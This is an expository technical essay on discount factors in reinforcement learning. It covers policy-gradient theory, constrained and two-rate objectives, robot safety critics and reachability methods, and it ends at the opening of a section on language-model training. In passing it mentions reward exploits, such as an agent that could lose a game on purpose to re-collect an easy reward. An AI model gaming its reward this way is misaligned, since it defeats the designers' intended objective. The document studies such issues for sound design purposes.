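where Q is the discounted return from step t onward and ψ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the action a_t more likely. Q already discounts whatever comes after step t. The γ^t in front discounts step t itself.

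Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight algorithms of this type in a popular software library, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation). All eight omit the outer γ^t, and only one of the original papers says so. A practical reason to omit it is that an agent would otherwise learn almost nothing from the later part of a long run. With γ = 0.99, the weight at step 500 is 0.007.

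Nota and Thomas prove that without γ^t, the update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent first chooses whether to continue or stop, and if it continues, it chooses whether to collect a reward of 1. Each choice has its own parameter. If the update were a gradient, the first parameter's effect on the second component of the update would equal the second parameter's effect on the first component. Without γ^t, one of these effects is γ times the other, so the update is not a gradient for any γ below 1.

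In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the agent must choose action A with the same probability in every state, and γ is 0, so only the first reward should count. In the first state, A brings 1 and B brings −1. In the second, A brings −2 followed by 100, while B brings 2 followed by −100. Always choosing A is better than always choosing B, with or without discounting. But A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's in the first state and 4 lower in the second, so an update that weights both states equally moves the agent towards B, which brings a total of −99 instead of 99. The exact gradient gives the second state no weight, so the agent learns to choose A. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for long tasks with γ at 0.99 or above.

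An October 2026 revision of the paper clarifies that the proof covers the plain update. Complete algorithms also reuse old data or add other terms, so the result doesn't automatically apply to them. Algorithms without γ^t also work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open the question of why.

According to *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019), the error arises because the update without γ^t accounts for how a new policy changes the value of each state, but not properly for how it changes which states the agent visits. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) interprets the update more favourably, as an approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* return, with an error at most proportional to 1 − γ.

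That interpretation extends to two critics, because the update for a sum of rewards and penalties is the sum of the separate updates. In a task that eventually ends, the reward part approximates the gradient of total reward with an error proportional to 1 − γ_r, and the penalty part approximates the gradient of total penalties with an error proportional to 1 − γ_c. So if both discount factors are close to 1, the learner roughly maximises total reward minus λ times total penalty, with no discounting. Under that objective, playing at every step is correct, since play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3.

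A two-critic learner can therefore be reasonable for optimising an objective with a single discount rate or no discounting, even if it optimises a two-rate objective poorly. But the approximation is bad when γ_c is low. With γ_c = 0.7, a harm ten steps after the action that caused it gets 3% of its proper weight in the update.

### Why the best plan changes with time

In the 1990s, Feinberg and Shwartz worked out the form of an exact solution to a two-rate objective. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that in some problems, even small ones, every policy that doesn't track the step number falls short of the best plan by a fixed margin, even if the policy randomises. In the play-and-work example, the margin is 0.20. But with finitely many states and actions, some best policy needs only the current state and the step number, and it stops changing after some step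 N.

Feinberg and Shwartz reduce the problem to an ordinary one by adding the step number to the state, which gives the terms the same shifting weights that Pitis later derived from axioms. The policy eventually settles because the more impatient term keeps losing weight, so the most that any change of plan can add to that term shrinks with every step. With finitely many states and actions, any action that is wrong for the patient term reduces that term by at least some fixed amount, measured from the step at which the agent takes it. Once the possible gain is below this amount, departing from the patient term's best actions cannot raise the total.

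The Feinberg–Shwartz algorithm turns this argument into a calculation. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, set it out with proofs. For two terms, the steps are:

1. Solve the problem for the more patient term alone, and list all the actions that are best for it in each state.
2. Find ε, the smallest loss that a single action outside the list can cause.
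3. Find the largest difference that any change of plan could make to the other term. Multiply it by (lower factor/higher factor)^n, and let N be the first step n at which the result is below ε. From step N on, use only listed actions.
4. If some states still have more than one listed action, choose among them by the other term.
5. Work backwards from step N to find the best actions for the earlier steps.

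In the play-and-work example, one step of play lowers the patient term by 0.3, so ε is 0.3. The play term can vary by at most 1, and (0.5/0.9)^n first falls below 0.3 at n = 3, so the agent must work from step 3 on. Backward induction from step 3 shows that it should also work at steps 1 and 2, and play at step 0.

The same calculation shows when penalties stop affecting the best plan except to break ties. Suppose γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.7, a collision carries a penalty of 20 and can happen at any step, and the smallest mistake about rewards loses 1 unit of reward. Changing plans can alter the penalty term by at most 20/(1 − 0.7), or about 67. From step 13 at the latest, the best plan maximizes reward, and collision penalties only break ties. If γ_c is higher than γ_r, penalties eventually determine the best plan and rewards only break ties.

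N can be very large. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, points out that when two actions have nearly equal value under the patient term, ε is tiny and the switch comes very late. With infinitely many states or actions, ε can be zero, and the policy may never stop changing. Carmon and Shwartz extend the method to discount curves made from infinitely many constant factors, provided that there is a largest factor and it is below 1. The hyperbola that fits human choices doesn't qualify, because it flattens so much that it eventually lies above every curve with a constant factor below 1.

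### Two rates and a budget

Work on constrained problems usually uses a single discount factor. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explicitly assumes one, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, defines separate factors for reward (γ_r) and cost (γ_c), but many popular algorithms rely on the two being equal so that the discounted sums of reward and cost merge into one. These algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward and train on the result as usual, raising λ while the agent is over its cost budget and lowering it while the agent is under.

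With a common discount factor, the agent also needs no step counter. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why. A policy's reward and cost depend only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. For any policy, there is one without a counter that has the same discounted frequencies, and therefore the same reward and cost.

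With two rates, the frequencies would have to match under both. If an agent plays once and then works forever, play takes up half of its discounted time at γ = 0.5 but a tenth at γ = 0.9. A policy without a counter, which plays with a fixed probability at each step, spends the same share of its discounted time on play at both rates.

*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, also by Feinberg and Shwartz, describes the best policy in this case. Early on, the policy may depend on the step number and choose some actions at random, but from some step onward it always takes the same action in a given state. Randomisation adds at most one extra action per constraint. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar limit for a single discount factor, where the best policy doesn't need to depend on the step number.

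The drone shows what this can mean for safety. The shortcut again brings a reward of 0.3 with γ_r = 0.9 and a cost of 0.5 with γ_c = 0.5, and the budget for total discounted cost is 0.1. Late violations use up little of the budget, while late rewards keep much more of their value, so the best policy saves its violations for later:

| Step | Chance of taking the shortcut | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
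| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| 4 and every later step | 1 | 0.0625 in total |

This policy stays within the budget and collects 2.1 of the 3.0 units of reward available to an unconstrained drone. With γ = 0.9 for both sums, the same budget would allow a policy without a counter to take the shortcut about once in 50 steps. A constraint with a short cost horizon restricts little beyond the start of the run.

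Using several discount factors can also make the calculation harder. With a common factor, linear programming finds the best policy efficiently. The blog post cites Feinberg's 2000 proof that with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor, it is NP-hard even to determine whether any policy satisfies them all. The problem is much easier with one reward and one cost, and *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for that case. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* keeps larger problems manageable by searching only policies without a step counter or randomness. This excludes plans like the drone's, some of which are best for the stated objective.

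### Separate factors as a learning device

Even when the true objective has one discount factor, each critic may learn better with its own. A sampled return includes everything that happens after an action, most of which may be unrelated to that action. A lower discount factor removes some of this noise, but it also gives less weight to the delayed effects the critic needs to estimate.

A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose an action changes the outcome d steps later, and every step adds independent random variation of the same size. The effect appears in the discounted sum with weight γ^d, while the typical size of the accumulated noise is proportional to 1/√(1 − γ²). The ratio of effect to noise is therefore proportional to

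γ^d √(1 − γ²)

which is highest when γ = √(d/(d + 1)).

| Delay of the effect | Best γ for detecting it | Weight the effect keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 steps | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 50 steps | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If harms follow an action after about 10 steps and rewards after about 50, γ_c = 0.95 and γ_r = 0.99 give the clearest estimates. This reason for using two rates doesn't depend on preferences. The two rates barely change the balance between reward and penalty, because both effects keep about 0.6 of their weight after these delays.

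The model does not justify a very short horizon for harms that take time to develop. For a harm ten steps away, the ratio of effect to noise is about a third below its best value with γ_c = 0.99, and about a ninth of the best value with γ_c = 0.7. Real effects are spread over many delays and real noise is not independent, so the exact numbers matter less than the general result that a horizon that is too short lowers the ratio far more than one that is somewhat too long.

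Errors also spread between estimates because critics usually learn from their own predictions. Each update moves the estimate for one state towards the immediate reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If every update adds an error of size e in the same direction, the total error can reach e/(1 − γ), which is 100e for γ = 0.99 but about 3e for γ = 0.7. A designer might therefore accept a shorter horizon for whichever critic has the larger errors.

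Amit and colleagues showed that lowering γ acts like a penalty on large value estimates. They found that the benefit depends strongly on how much data there is, which states it covers, and how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the process is. An agent's reward and penalty critics normally learn from the same runs, so these properties are not by themselves a reason to use different discount factors, though differences in noise or delay might be.

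A training factor chosen for these reasons should change when the data improve. With data from ten times as many flights, a drone's designer could use a longer safety horizon, and should do so if late crashes matter as much as early ones. A designer who cares less about late crashes would leave γ_c unchanged.

### An exploration bonus with its own factor

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two discount factors in this way to train an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. They added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One neural network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large on screens unlike those the agent has seen before.

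The agent had one critic for the game's own reward and one for the bonus, and added their estimates. In the main experiments, the discount factor was 0.999 for game reward and 0.99 for the bonus, giving effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps. Raising the factor for game reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the factor for the bonus to 0.999 as well made it worse. This comparison is weak evidence for any particular pair of factors because it averaged only five runs, and because the scores were very different when Burda and colleagues repeated the best setting with ten new runs and later code.

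Having two critics did not help by itself, since a single critic did slightly better when both streams used a discount rate of 0.99 and stopped at "game over". Separate critics were useful because they let Burda and colleagues treat the streams differently, and not only in their discount rates. The researchers continued the sum of bonuses into the next game, because an agent that expected no more bonuses after losing might be too cautious to explore. They stopped the sum of game rewards at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

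The bonus was there to help the agent find game rewards, and its lower discount factor was not based on a view about when novelty is valuable. But the bonus still affected the agent's behaviour after the agent had learned to collect the rewards within its reach. The agent then often played with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did so because such moments were hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience.

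The method is a modified version of PPO, so it is one of the two-critic learners that leave out γ^t, and its success doesn't show that it optimised a two-rate objective. This kind of bonus also doesn't require two rates. The agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) used a discount factor of 0.997 for both streams, although it differed from this method in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

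### Discount factors that belong to states

Another method with two discount factors avoids the reversals. It trains agents to follow rules written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter the restricted zone, and keep returning to the charger". Software turns the rule into a state machine that tracks the agent's progress. Some of the machine's states are *accepting*, and a run satisfies the rule if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

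Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, analyse a reward that Bozkurt and others introduced in 2020. The agent earns 1 − γ_B in each accepting state and nothing elsewhere. The discount factor is γ_B for a step from an accepting state and a higher number, γ, for a step from any other state. If γ is 1, the time between accepting visits costs nothing. A run with endless visits earns

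(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

and a run with only k visits earns 1 − γ_B^k. With γ_B = 0.99, five visits earn about 0.05. The average return is therefore close to the probability of satisfying the rule, provided that γ_B is close enough to 1.

Here the discount factor depends on the agent's state and shrinks all later rewards by the same proportion, which Pitis's theorem allows. The agent needs only one critic and has no reason to reverse its plans.

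Late violations can still count for too little. For the rule "never enter the restricted zone", every safe step can be an accepting visit. A drone that enters the zone after 100 safe steps has broken the rule but has already earned 0.63 of the maximum. The original method reduces this problem by moving both discount factors towards 1 during training.

Setting γ to exactly 1, as several later papers allow, creates a different problem. Xuan and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two states that it can never leave. One is accepting and has a value of 1, while the other never gives any reward, so its true value is 0. But the equation that the critic has to satisfy only requires the second state's value to equal itself, which is true of any number. If the critic's estimate for that state is 2, the agent chooses it over the accepting state.

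Xuan and colleagues prove that the equation has only the correct solution if the critic assigns 0 to every group of states that the agent can't leave and that contains no accepting state. These groups depend on the policy, and *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) warns that the condition may fail while the policy is changing. A γ slightly below 1 also guarantees a single solution, but it reduces the value while the agent waits between visits to accepting states.

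## Short and long safety horizons in robot experiments

A robot that learns by trial and error will fall over, drop things and hit walls, and any of these can damage it. To reduce such accidents, some researchers train a *safety critic*, which estimates the discounted chance of a future safety violation. The critic has its own discount factor, γ_c. Two methods from 2020 set γ_c between 0.5 and 0.85, so their critics covered only the next few steps. Several methods from 2026 use values closer to 1.

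### How a safety critic works

The designer gives every state a label c, which is 1 if the state breaks the safety rule and 0 if it does not. A run ends at its first violation. Training moves the critic's estimate Q for the present state and action towards

Q = c + (1 − c)γ_c Q′

where Q′ is the estimate for the next state and action. If the present state is a violation, c is 1, the second term vanishes and Q is 1. Otherwise Q is γ_c times the estimate one step later.

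Suppose a drone is drifting towards a wall and will hit it in three steps if it follows its current policy. With γ_c = 0.7, the estimate is 1 at the wall, 0.7 one step away, 0.49 two steps away and 0.34 three steps away. If the chance of a collision is only 50%, the estimate three steps away is 0.17.

A run contains at most one violation, so Q lies between 0 and 1. If γ_c were 1, Q would be the probability that a violation ever happens.

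### Why a veto does not reverse plans

A designer could multiply Q by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the estimate of future reward, which would produce a two-critic learner. The other option is to use the critic as a veto. Before each action, the software checks Q for the task policy's proposed action, and if Q is above a threshold ε, the robot does something safer. A violation with probability p, d steps away, triggers the veto when pγ_c^d > ε.

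An agent reverses its plans when it adds two sums whose relative weight changes with delay. A veto adds nothing to the reward and depends only on the state and the proposed action, so it blocks the same actions in a given state whether the agent made its plan ten steps ago or just now. The task policy then has an ordinary problem with one discount factor, in which vetoed actions have different results.

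Suppose that entering the crowded square on its shortcut gives the drone a 30% chance of hitting someone at the next step. With γ_c = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is above ε, so the veto blocks the shortcut however large the reward. A drone that has learned this will not set out for the square. If the chance is 10%, the estimate is 0.07, and the drone can plan the shortcut and then take it. In both cases, the drone has no reason to depart from its original plan.

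This argument assumes that the critic has stopped changing. During training the critic keeps learning, so it may later block an action that it now allows. Some methods also combine the veto with a penalty in the training objective, which reintroduces the summing.

### SQRL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The robot first trains its safety critic on an easier task, in a setting where accidents are tolerable. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to filter its actions. At each step the software draws several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above ε and picks from the rest. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate.

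The default settings were γ_c = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, but one task used γ_c = 0.65. With the defaults, when an action is certain to lead to a violation, the veto blocks it only if the violation is at most six steps away. Runs in the three simulated tasks lasted 30, 100 and 500 steps.

In the shortest task, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or by going the long way round. With SQRL, the agent fell in 1% of runs while learning. In the longest, a four-legged robot that has practised at 0.3 metres per second learns to run at 0.4. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time, and a robot trained by the same basic algorithm without a safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method, but turned it better with the unconstrained algorithm.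 Srinivasan and colleagues say that SQRL can be overly cautious here, so a short horizon does not rule out excessive caution.

The threshold also strongly affects how cautious the agent is. In the lava task, it took the long way round with ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues explain the discount factor as a limit on how far back from a failure the critic assigns blame. The discount is there to help the critic learn, and nothing in the paper suggests that a fall in twenty steps matters less than a fall in two. They tuned γ_c and ε during the practice phase because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

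In addition to its veto, SQRL applies a penalty in the second phase by subtracting a multiple of the safety critic's estimate from the policy's objective. The experiments do not separate the effects of the penalty and the veto.

### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) gave the robot two policies. The task policy was trained only to maximise reward. When the safety critic's estimate for its proposed action exceeds ε, a recovery policy trained to minimise that estimate takes over. The software records the result as if the robot had carried out the proposed action, so the task policy learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

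The paper states its goal as a constrained problem, with separate discount factors for reward and risk and a limit on the risk measured from the start of a run. When the two factors differ, this limit lets an agent delay its violations. The paper's method is stricter because it checks every action.

These settings are for the version whose recovery policy does not use a model of the robot's movements. The last column shows the maximum number of steps away that a violation can be and still trigger the veto, if the violation is certain to happen.

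| Task | γ_c | ε | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

A robot's caution depends on its safety threshold as well as its discount factor. The robot in the first navigation task and the surgical robot have very different values of γ_c, but both get five steps of warning because the surgical robot has a much lower threshold. They differ on uncertain hazards, though. A 20% chance of a violation at the next step gives an estimate of 0.16 in the navigation task, which is within the threshold, and 0.11 for the surgical robot, which is above its threshold.

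Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods in the six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They scored each method by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On the surgical robot it scored about 3 times higher. However, that comparison used only three runs and included only one of the five earlier methods and an agent with no safety measures.

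Three of the five methods, including SQRL, train the task policy on reward minus a multiple of the safety critic's estimate. The comparison is therefore partly between a veto and a penalty subtracted from reward, and it favours the veto. It is less informative about horizons, because the researchers tuned γ_c and ε for Recovery RL first and gave the same values to every other method that used a safety critic. A method that adds up penalties may need a longer horizon than one that only has to stop the robot in time. In the block-lifting task, the horizons also differed, since the most successful version of Recovery RL used γ_c = 0.85 while the settings for two of the other methods list 0.75.

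The original version of RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation), another of the five, maximises exactly the two-rate objective. But Thananjeyan and colleagues changed it to penalise the safety critic's estimate at every step, not just the violation, and to discount these penalties at the same rate as the reward. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.7, a certain violation 20 steps away lowers the two-rate objective by only 0.0008λ. It lowers the modified objective by about 2.8λ, because the agent is also penalised for the rising risk at each earlier step. The poor results of this baseline are therefore not evidence against the two-rate objective.

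In a sensitivity test on the block-lifting task, the results of three of the summing methods depended heavily on the penalty weight λ, while Recovery RL had few violations over a range of thresholds. So a threshold may be easier to set than a penalty weight. But γ_c stayed fixed while the threshold varied, so this part of the test does not show how much the horizon matters.

A direct test would keep γ_r fixed, vary γ_c, retune λ for each value of γ_c, and count violations without discounting them. Neither 2020 paper does this.

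Both papers also omit their discount factor for task reward. They use soft actor-critic, which usually runs with a discount factor of 0.99. If they kept that value, the robots' horizon was about 100 steps for rewards and 2 to 7 steps for harm, the opposite of the usual human pattern. But people's discount rates describe how much they mind a delayed loss, while these values of γ_c were chosen for how well the veto worked.

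### Harms beyond the horizon

At γ_c = 0.7, a violation that is certain to happen 20 steps later has an estimate of only 0.0008. The designer would have to set the threshold ε below that to catch it, but a neural network's estimates are unlikely to be that accurate.

Whether a short horizon is a problem depends on how long the robot needs to recover. The veto applies at every step, so it only has to start while the robot can still avoid a collision. For a drone that acts ten times a second, six steps of warning last 0.6 seconds. That is enough if the drone can stop in half a second, but if it needs two seconds, the veto starts too late to prevent the collision.

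Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block-lifting task, it was in control for 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it. The researchers note that late warnings count as failures of the recovery policy in these figures, so the figures do not show whether the horizon was too short or the recovery policy too weak. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control for any of the violations, so the critic never detected the danger.

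### When a longer horizon makes a robot too cautious

Raising γ_c can give earlier warning of danger, but only up to a point. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates across their navigation tasks for several values of γ_c. With a higher γ_c, the estimates rose more gradually near obstacles. With the highest, large estimates covered so much of the map that it was hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

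A simple model explains why. Suppose a half-trained drone has a chance h of crashing at each step, wherever it is. Its safety estimate in ordinary flight is then

γ_c h/(1 − γ_c(1 − h))

The table compares this estimate, for h = 2%, with the estimates for a crash that is certain to happen in 5 or 20 steps.

| γ_c | Ordinary flight | Certain crash in 5 steps | Certain crash in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
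| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With γ_c = 0.7, a threshold of 0.1 separates ordinary flight from a crash 5 steps away, but it misses a crash 20 steps away. With γ_c = 0.99, the same threshold vetoes everything, including ordinary flight. Raising it to 0.75 would catch both crashes and permit ordinary flight, but with little room for error, because ordinary flight scores 0.66 and the more distant crash scores 0.82.

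The high estimate for ordinary flight is correct, because a drone with a 2% chance of crashing at each step has an 87% chance of crashing within 100 steps. The caution comes from judging the next action by all the mistakes an unskilled policy will make later. Srinivasan and colleagues had the same problem in training. Careful actions looked dangerous in data from early, unskilled policies because reckless actions followed them, so the researchers trained the critic mostly on recent runs in which it could already veto actions.

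The problem shrinks as the robot improves. If the drone's crash rate falls to 0.1% per step, the estimate for ordinary flight at γ_c = 0.99 drops to 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 works again. A designer could therefore start with a short safety horizon and lengthen it during training.

Those plots are the only evidence *Recovery RL* gives for this kind of caution. The critics in them were trained only on prepared data from runs that steered the agent into the nearest obstacle, which may have contributed to the blur. The paper does not report how many tasks a robot completes with each value of γ_c.

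### Discounting the worst moment

Another family of methods, *reachability analysis*, asks how bad the worst future moment will be. It uses a safety signal ℓ that is negative in safe states and positive in a violation, such as the distance by which a drone is too close to a wall. The value V of a state is the highest ℓ that will ever occur from there on. If V is negative, the robot stays safe for ever. Without discounting, V satisfies

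V = max(ℓ, V′)

where V′ is the value of the next state.

Like the equation for logic-based rewards with γ = 1, this one has false solutions. For a drone hovering safely in one place with ℓ = −1, it allows V = 5 as well as the true value of −1, so a false alarm could last for ever. In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this by adding a discount factor:

V = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ max(ℓ, V′)

For the hovering drone, the only solution is now −1.

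The drawback is that V reacts late. Suppose ℓ is −1 on every step until a crash and 1 from then on. At d steps before the crash, the equation gives V = 2γ^d − 1, which is positive only if γ^d is above one half. V turns positive 6 steps before the crash with γ = 0.9, and 68 steps before it with γ = 0.99. The sign of V shows whether a crash will ever happen only as γ approaches 1. Researchers therefore start training with a lower γ, which makes learning stable, and raise it gradually.

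Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, found that a high γ is not enough. They trained critics for a humanoid robot with 37 joints, which had to keep its balance or avoid moving obstacles. The standard method updates each estimate from the one a single step later, so estimates for earlier states are slow to reflect a fall. Their alternative picks a random number of steps, takes the highest ℓ observed over those steps, and only sometimes includes the critic's own estimate for the state at the end. Their parameter λ sets the average number of steps and is unrelated to the penalty weight.

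The critics only predicted whether a policy the researchers had already trained was heading toward a violation, and did not control the robot. The table shows how much of the time from the start of a run to the violation remained when the critic first gave a warning.

| Average steps per update | Balance, simulated | Balance, real robot | Obstacles, simulated | Obstacles, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
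| 100 | over 99.9% | 81% | 99% | 74% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 82% | 99% | 72% |
| 2 | 57% | 84% | 45% | 49% |
| 1 | 26% | 74% | 24% | 41% |
| Standard method, γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 | 22% | 62% | 23% | 14% |

The standard method ended with a nominal horizon of 100 steps but gave little warning in simulation. In the balance task, it labelled about half of the doomed states as safe, compared with 0.2% for the 100-step version. All the critics trained for only 2,000 updates, so the standard method might do better with more. But a designer who sets γ_c = 0.99 shouldn't assume that the trained critic predicts failures 100 steps ahead.

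On the real robot, the long look-ahead lost its advantage in the balance task. The differences between 81%, 82% and 84% are small compared with the variation between runs, though the 100-step critic still had the smallest average error in V. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the robot's balance hard to predict far ahead. The longer look-ahead clearly helped with the obstacles, which were tracked by a motion-capture system and moved along smooth paths that were easier to predict. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the look-ahead to the usual time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

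### The same estimate with a longer horizon

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, study robots that have to work out which task they face while doing it. Their safety critic estimates the chance of staying safe, given what the robot knows so far. They interpret the critic's discount factor, which is separate from the one for reward, as the chance that the run continues after each step, so the critic's value is the probability that the run ends before any violation.

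If the two discount factors are equal, this is one minus the quantity that SQRL's critic estimates. SQRL's γ_c of 0.7 thus corresponds to a 30% chance after every step that the danger goes away, which is hardly realistic for a robot running 500 steps. Li and colleagues prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the value approaches the probability of never having a violation.

The paper tests the method on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. In one experiment, the target speed ranged from 0 to 3 and the limit was 1.5, so some of the 30 test tasks rewarded the robot for breaking the limit. The robot had almost no violations and still earned competitive rewards, whereas a standard method with a cost budget reduced violations but not to near zero. Each result averages three runs. The safety critic both overrides actions and enters the task policy's objective, and the paper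 does not test different discount factors, so the horizon may not explain the improvement.

### Putting the look-ahead into the cost

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a car to swerve around obstacles on slippery roads. They used three discount factors. One applies to a reachability value V, learned from recordings of extreme driving. The other two are γ_r for reward and γ_c for a safety cost with an upper limit. The cost is 0 when V is negative or zero and rises to 1 as V grows, so the penalty begins when the car enters a state from which it is likely to crash or skid, even if it hasn't touched anything.

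This makes a low γ_c much less harmful. If a cost of 1 appeared only in a crash 20 steps away, γ_c = 0.7 would shrink it to 0.0008. If the car instead incurs that cost at every step from the moment the crash becomes unavoidable, the discounted total at that moment is about 3.3. The critic that calculates V predicts what lies ahead, so γ_c is needed only for summing the costs. Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and with a real vehicle, the car reached its goal more often, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins than with the comparison methods.

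### Discounted success and better recovery

Discounting can also make a robot too cautious when the critic estimates the probability of success. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a robot to have at least a given probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe area. Their critic calculates a lower bound on that probability, in which a success after T steps counts only as γ^T. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time and needs 100 steps, the lower bound is about 0.35 with γ = 0.99 and 0.86 with γ = 0.999, so a designer who requires 0.9 would reject the robot in both cases.

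A safety critic that discounts failures underestimates distant dangers. If it discounts successes instead, it underrates long but safe routes. Pan and colleagues correct for this second error by dividing the critic's estimate by an estimate of the average γ^T among successful runs. The corrected number is more realistic but no longer a guaranteed minimum. In simulated tests, their method met the safety requirement more often than the alternatives and at lower cost.

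Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, reduce caution by making the robot better at recovering. They first train a backup policy to reach a small region that is known to be safe. A backup run scores β^N if it gets there in N steps without a violation and 0 if it fails, where β is a discount factor separate from the one for task reward. Any β between 0 and 1 favors reaching the region in fewer steps, so if the robot's movements are predictable, the choice of β does not affect which route is best from a given state.

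The task policy then learns with a layer that changes each of its actions only as much as needed to ensure that the backup policy can always bring the robot to safety. A better backup policy gives the task policy more freedom.

In one test, a simulated vehicle had to follow a winding path that went 2.5 metres to either side, while a safety rule kept it within 1.8 metres of the centre. Yun and colleagues compared their method with plain penalties, over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each:

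| Method | Sideways error (metres) | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 0.53 | 1.8% |
| Large penalty | 1.11 | 100% |
| Safety layer, hand-designed backup | 0.97 | 100% |
| Safety layer, learned backup | 0.53 | 100% |

The safety layer with a learned backup policy was both accurate and safe, whereas with a plain penalty the designer had to choose between the two. The safety layer also had no violations in a harder test, in which a simulated quadrotor flew loops under a ceiling. Learning the backup policy cut the average position error in that test from 1.34 to 0.59 metres.

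The guarantee comes from the layer, whatever the discount factors, and requires accurate equations for the robot's movements. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained quadrotor, every episode included a violation. When they added it only after training, the quadrotor was completely safe but followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately.

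## Penalties and horizons in the training of language models

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. The robots' safety critics predicted only a few steps ahead, but a model's answer to a maths problem can run to thousands of tokens, and the score usually comes at the end. Most training of this kind uses no discounting (γ = 1). *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that the standard methods for training on human feedback had not used discount rates, and suggests that models trained to reason at length may need them.

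### One score for the whole answer

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual reward set-up for maths in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. A checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and earlier tokens receive no reward. Without discounting, the return from any token onward equals the final reward. Training therefore credits every token of a correct response equally, including false starts.

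Agents that search the web or run code often get a single score too. Ma, Yang and colleagues point out that training can then penalise a correct use of a tool because the final answer was wrong.

Discounting at each token would move credit towards the end of the answer. With γ = 0.99, a token 1,000 places before the end gets 0.00004 of the score, and with γ = 0.999 it gets 0.37. Because answers are long, even γ = 0.999 gives a short horizon.

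Designers usually add penalties to the score, commonly for running past the length limit, formatting output badly or drifting too far from a *reference model*, which is often an earlier version of the same model. The drift penalty keeps each change to the model small. Ayoub and colleagues explain that without it, a model under pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

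### A direct test of unequal rates

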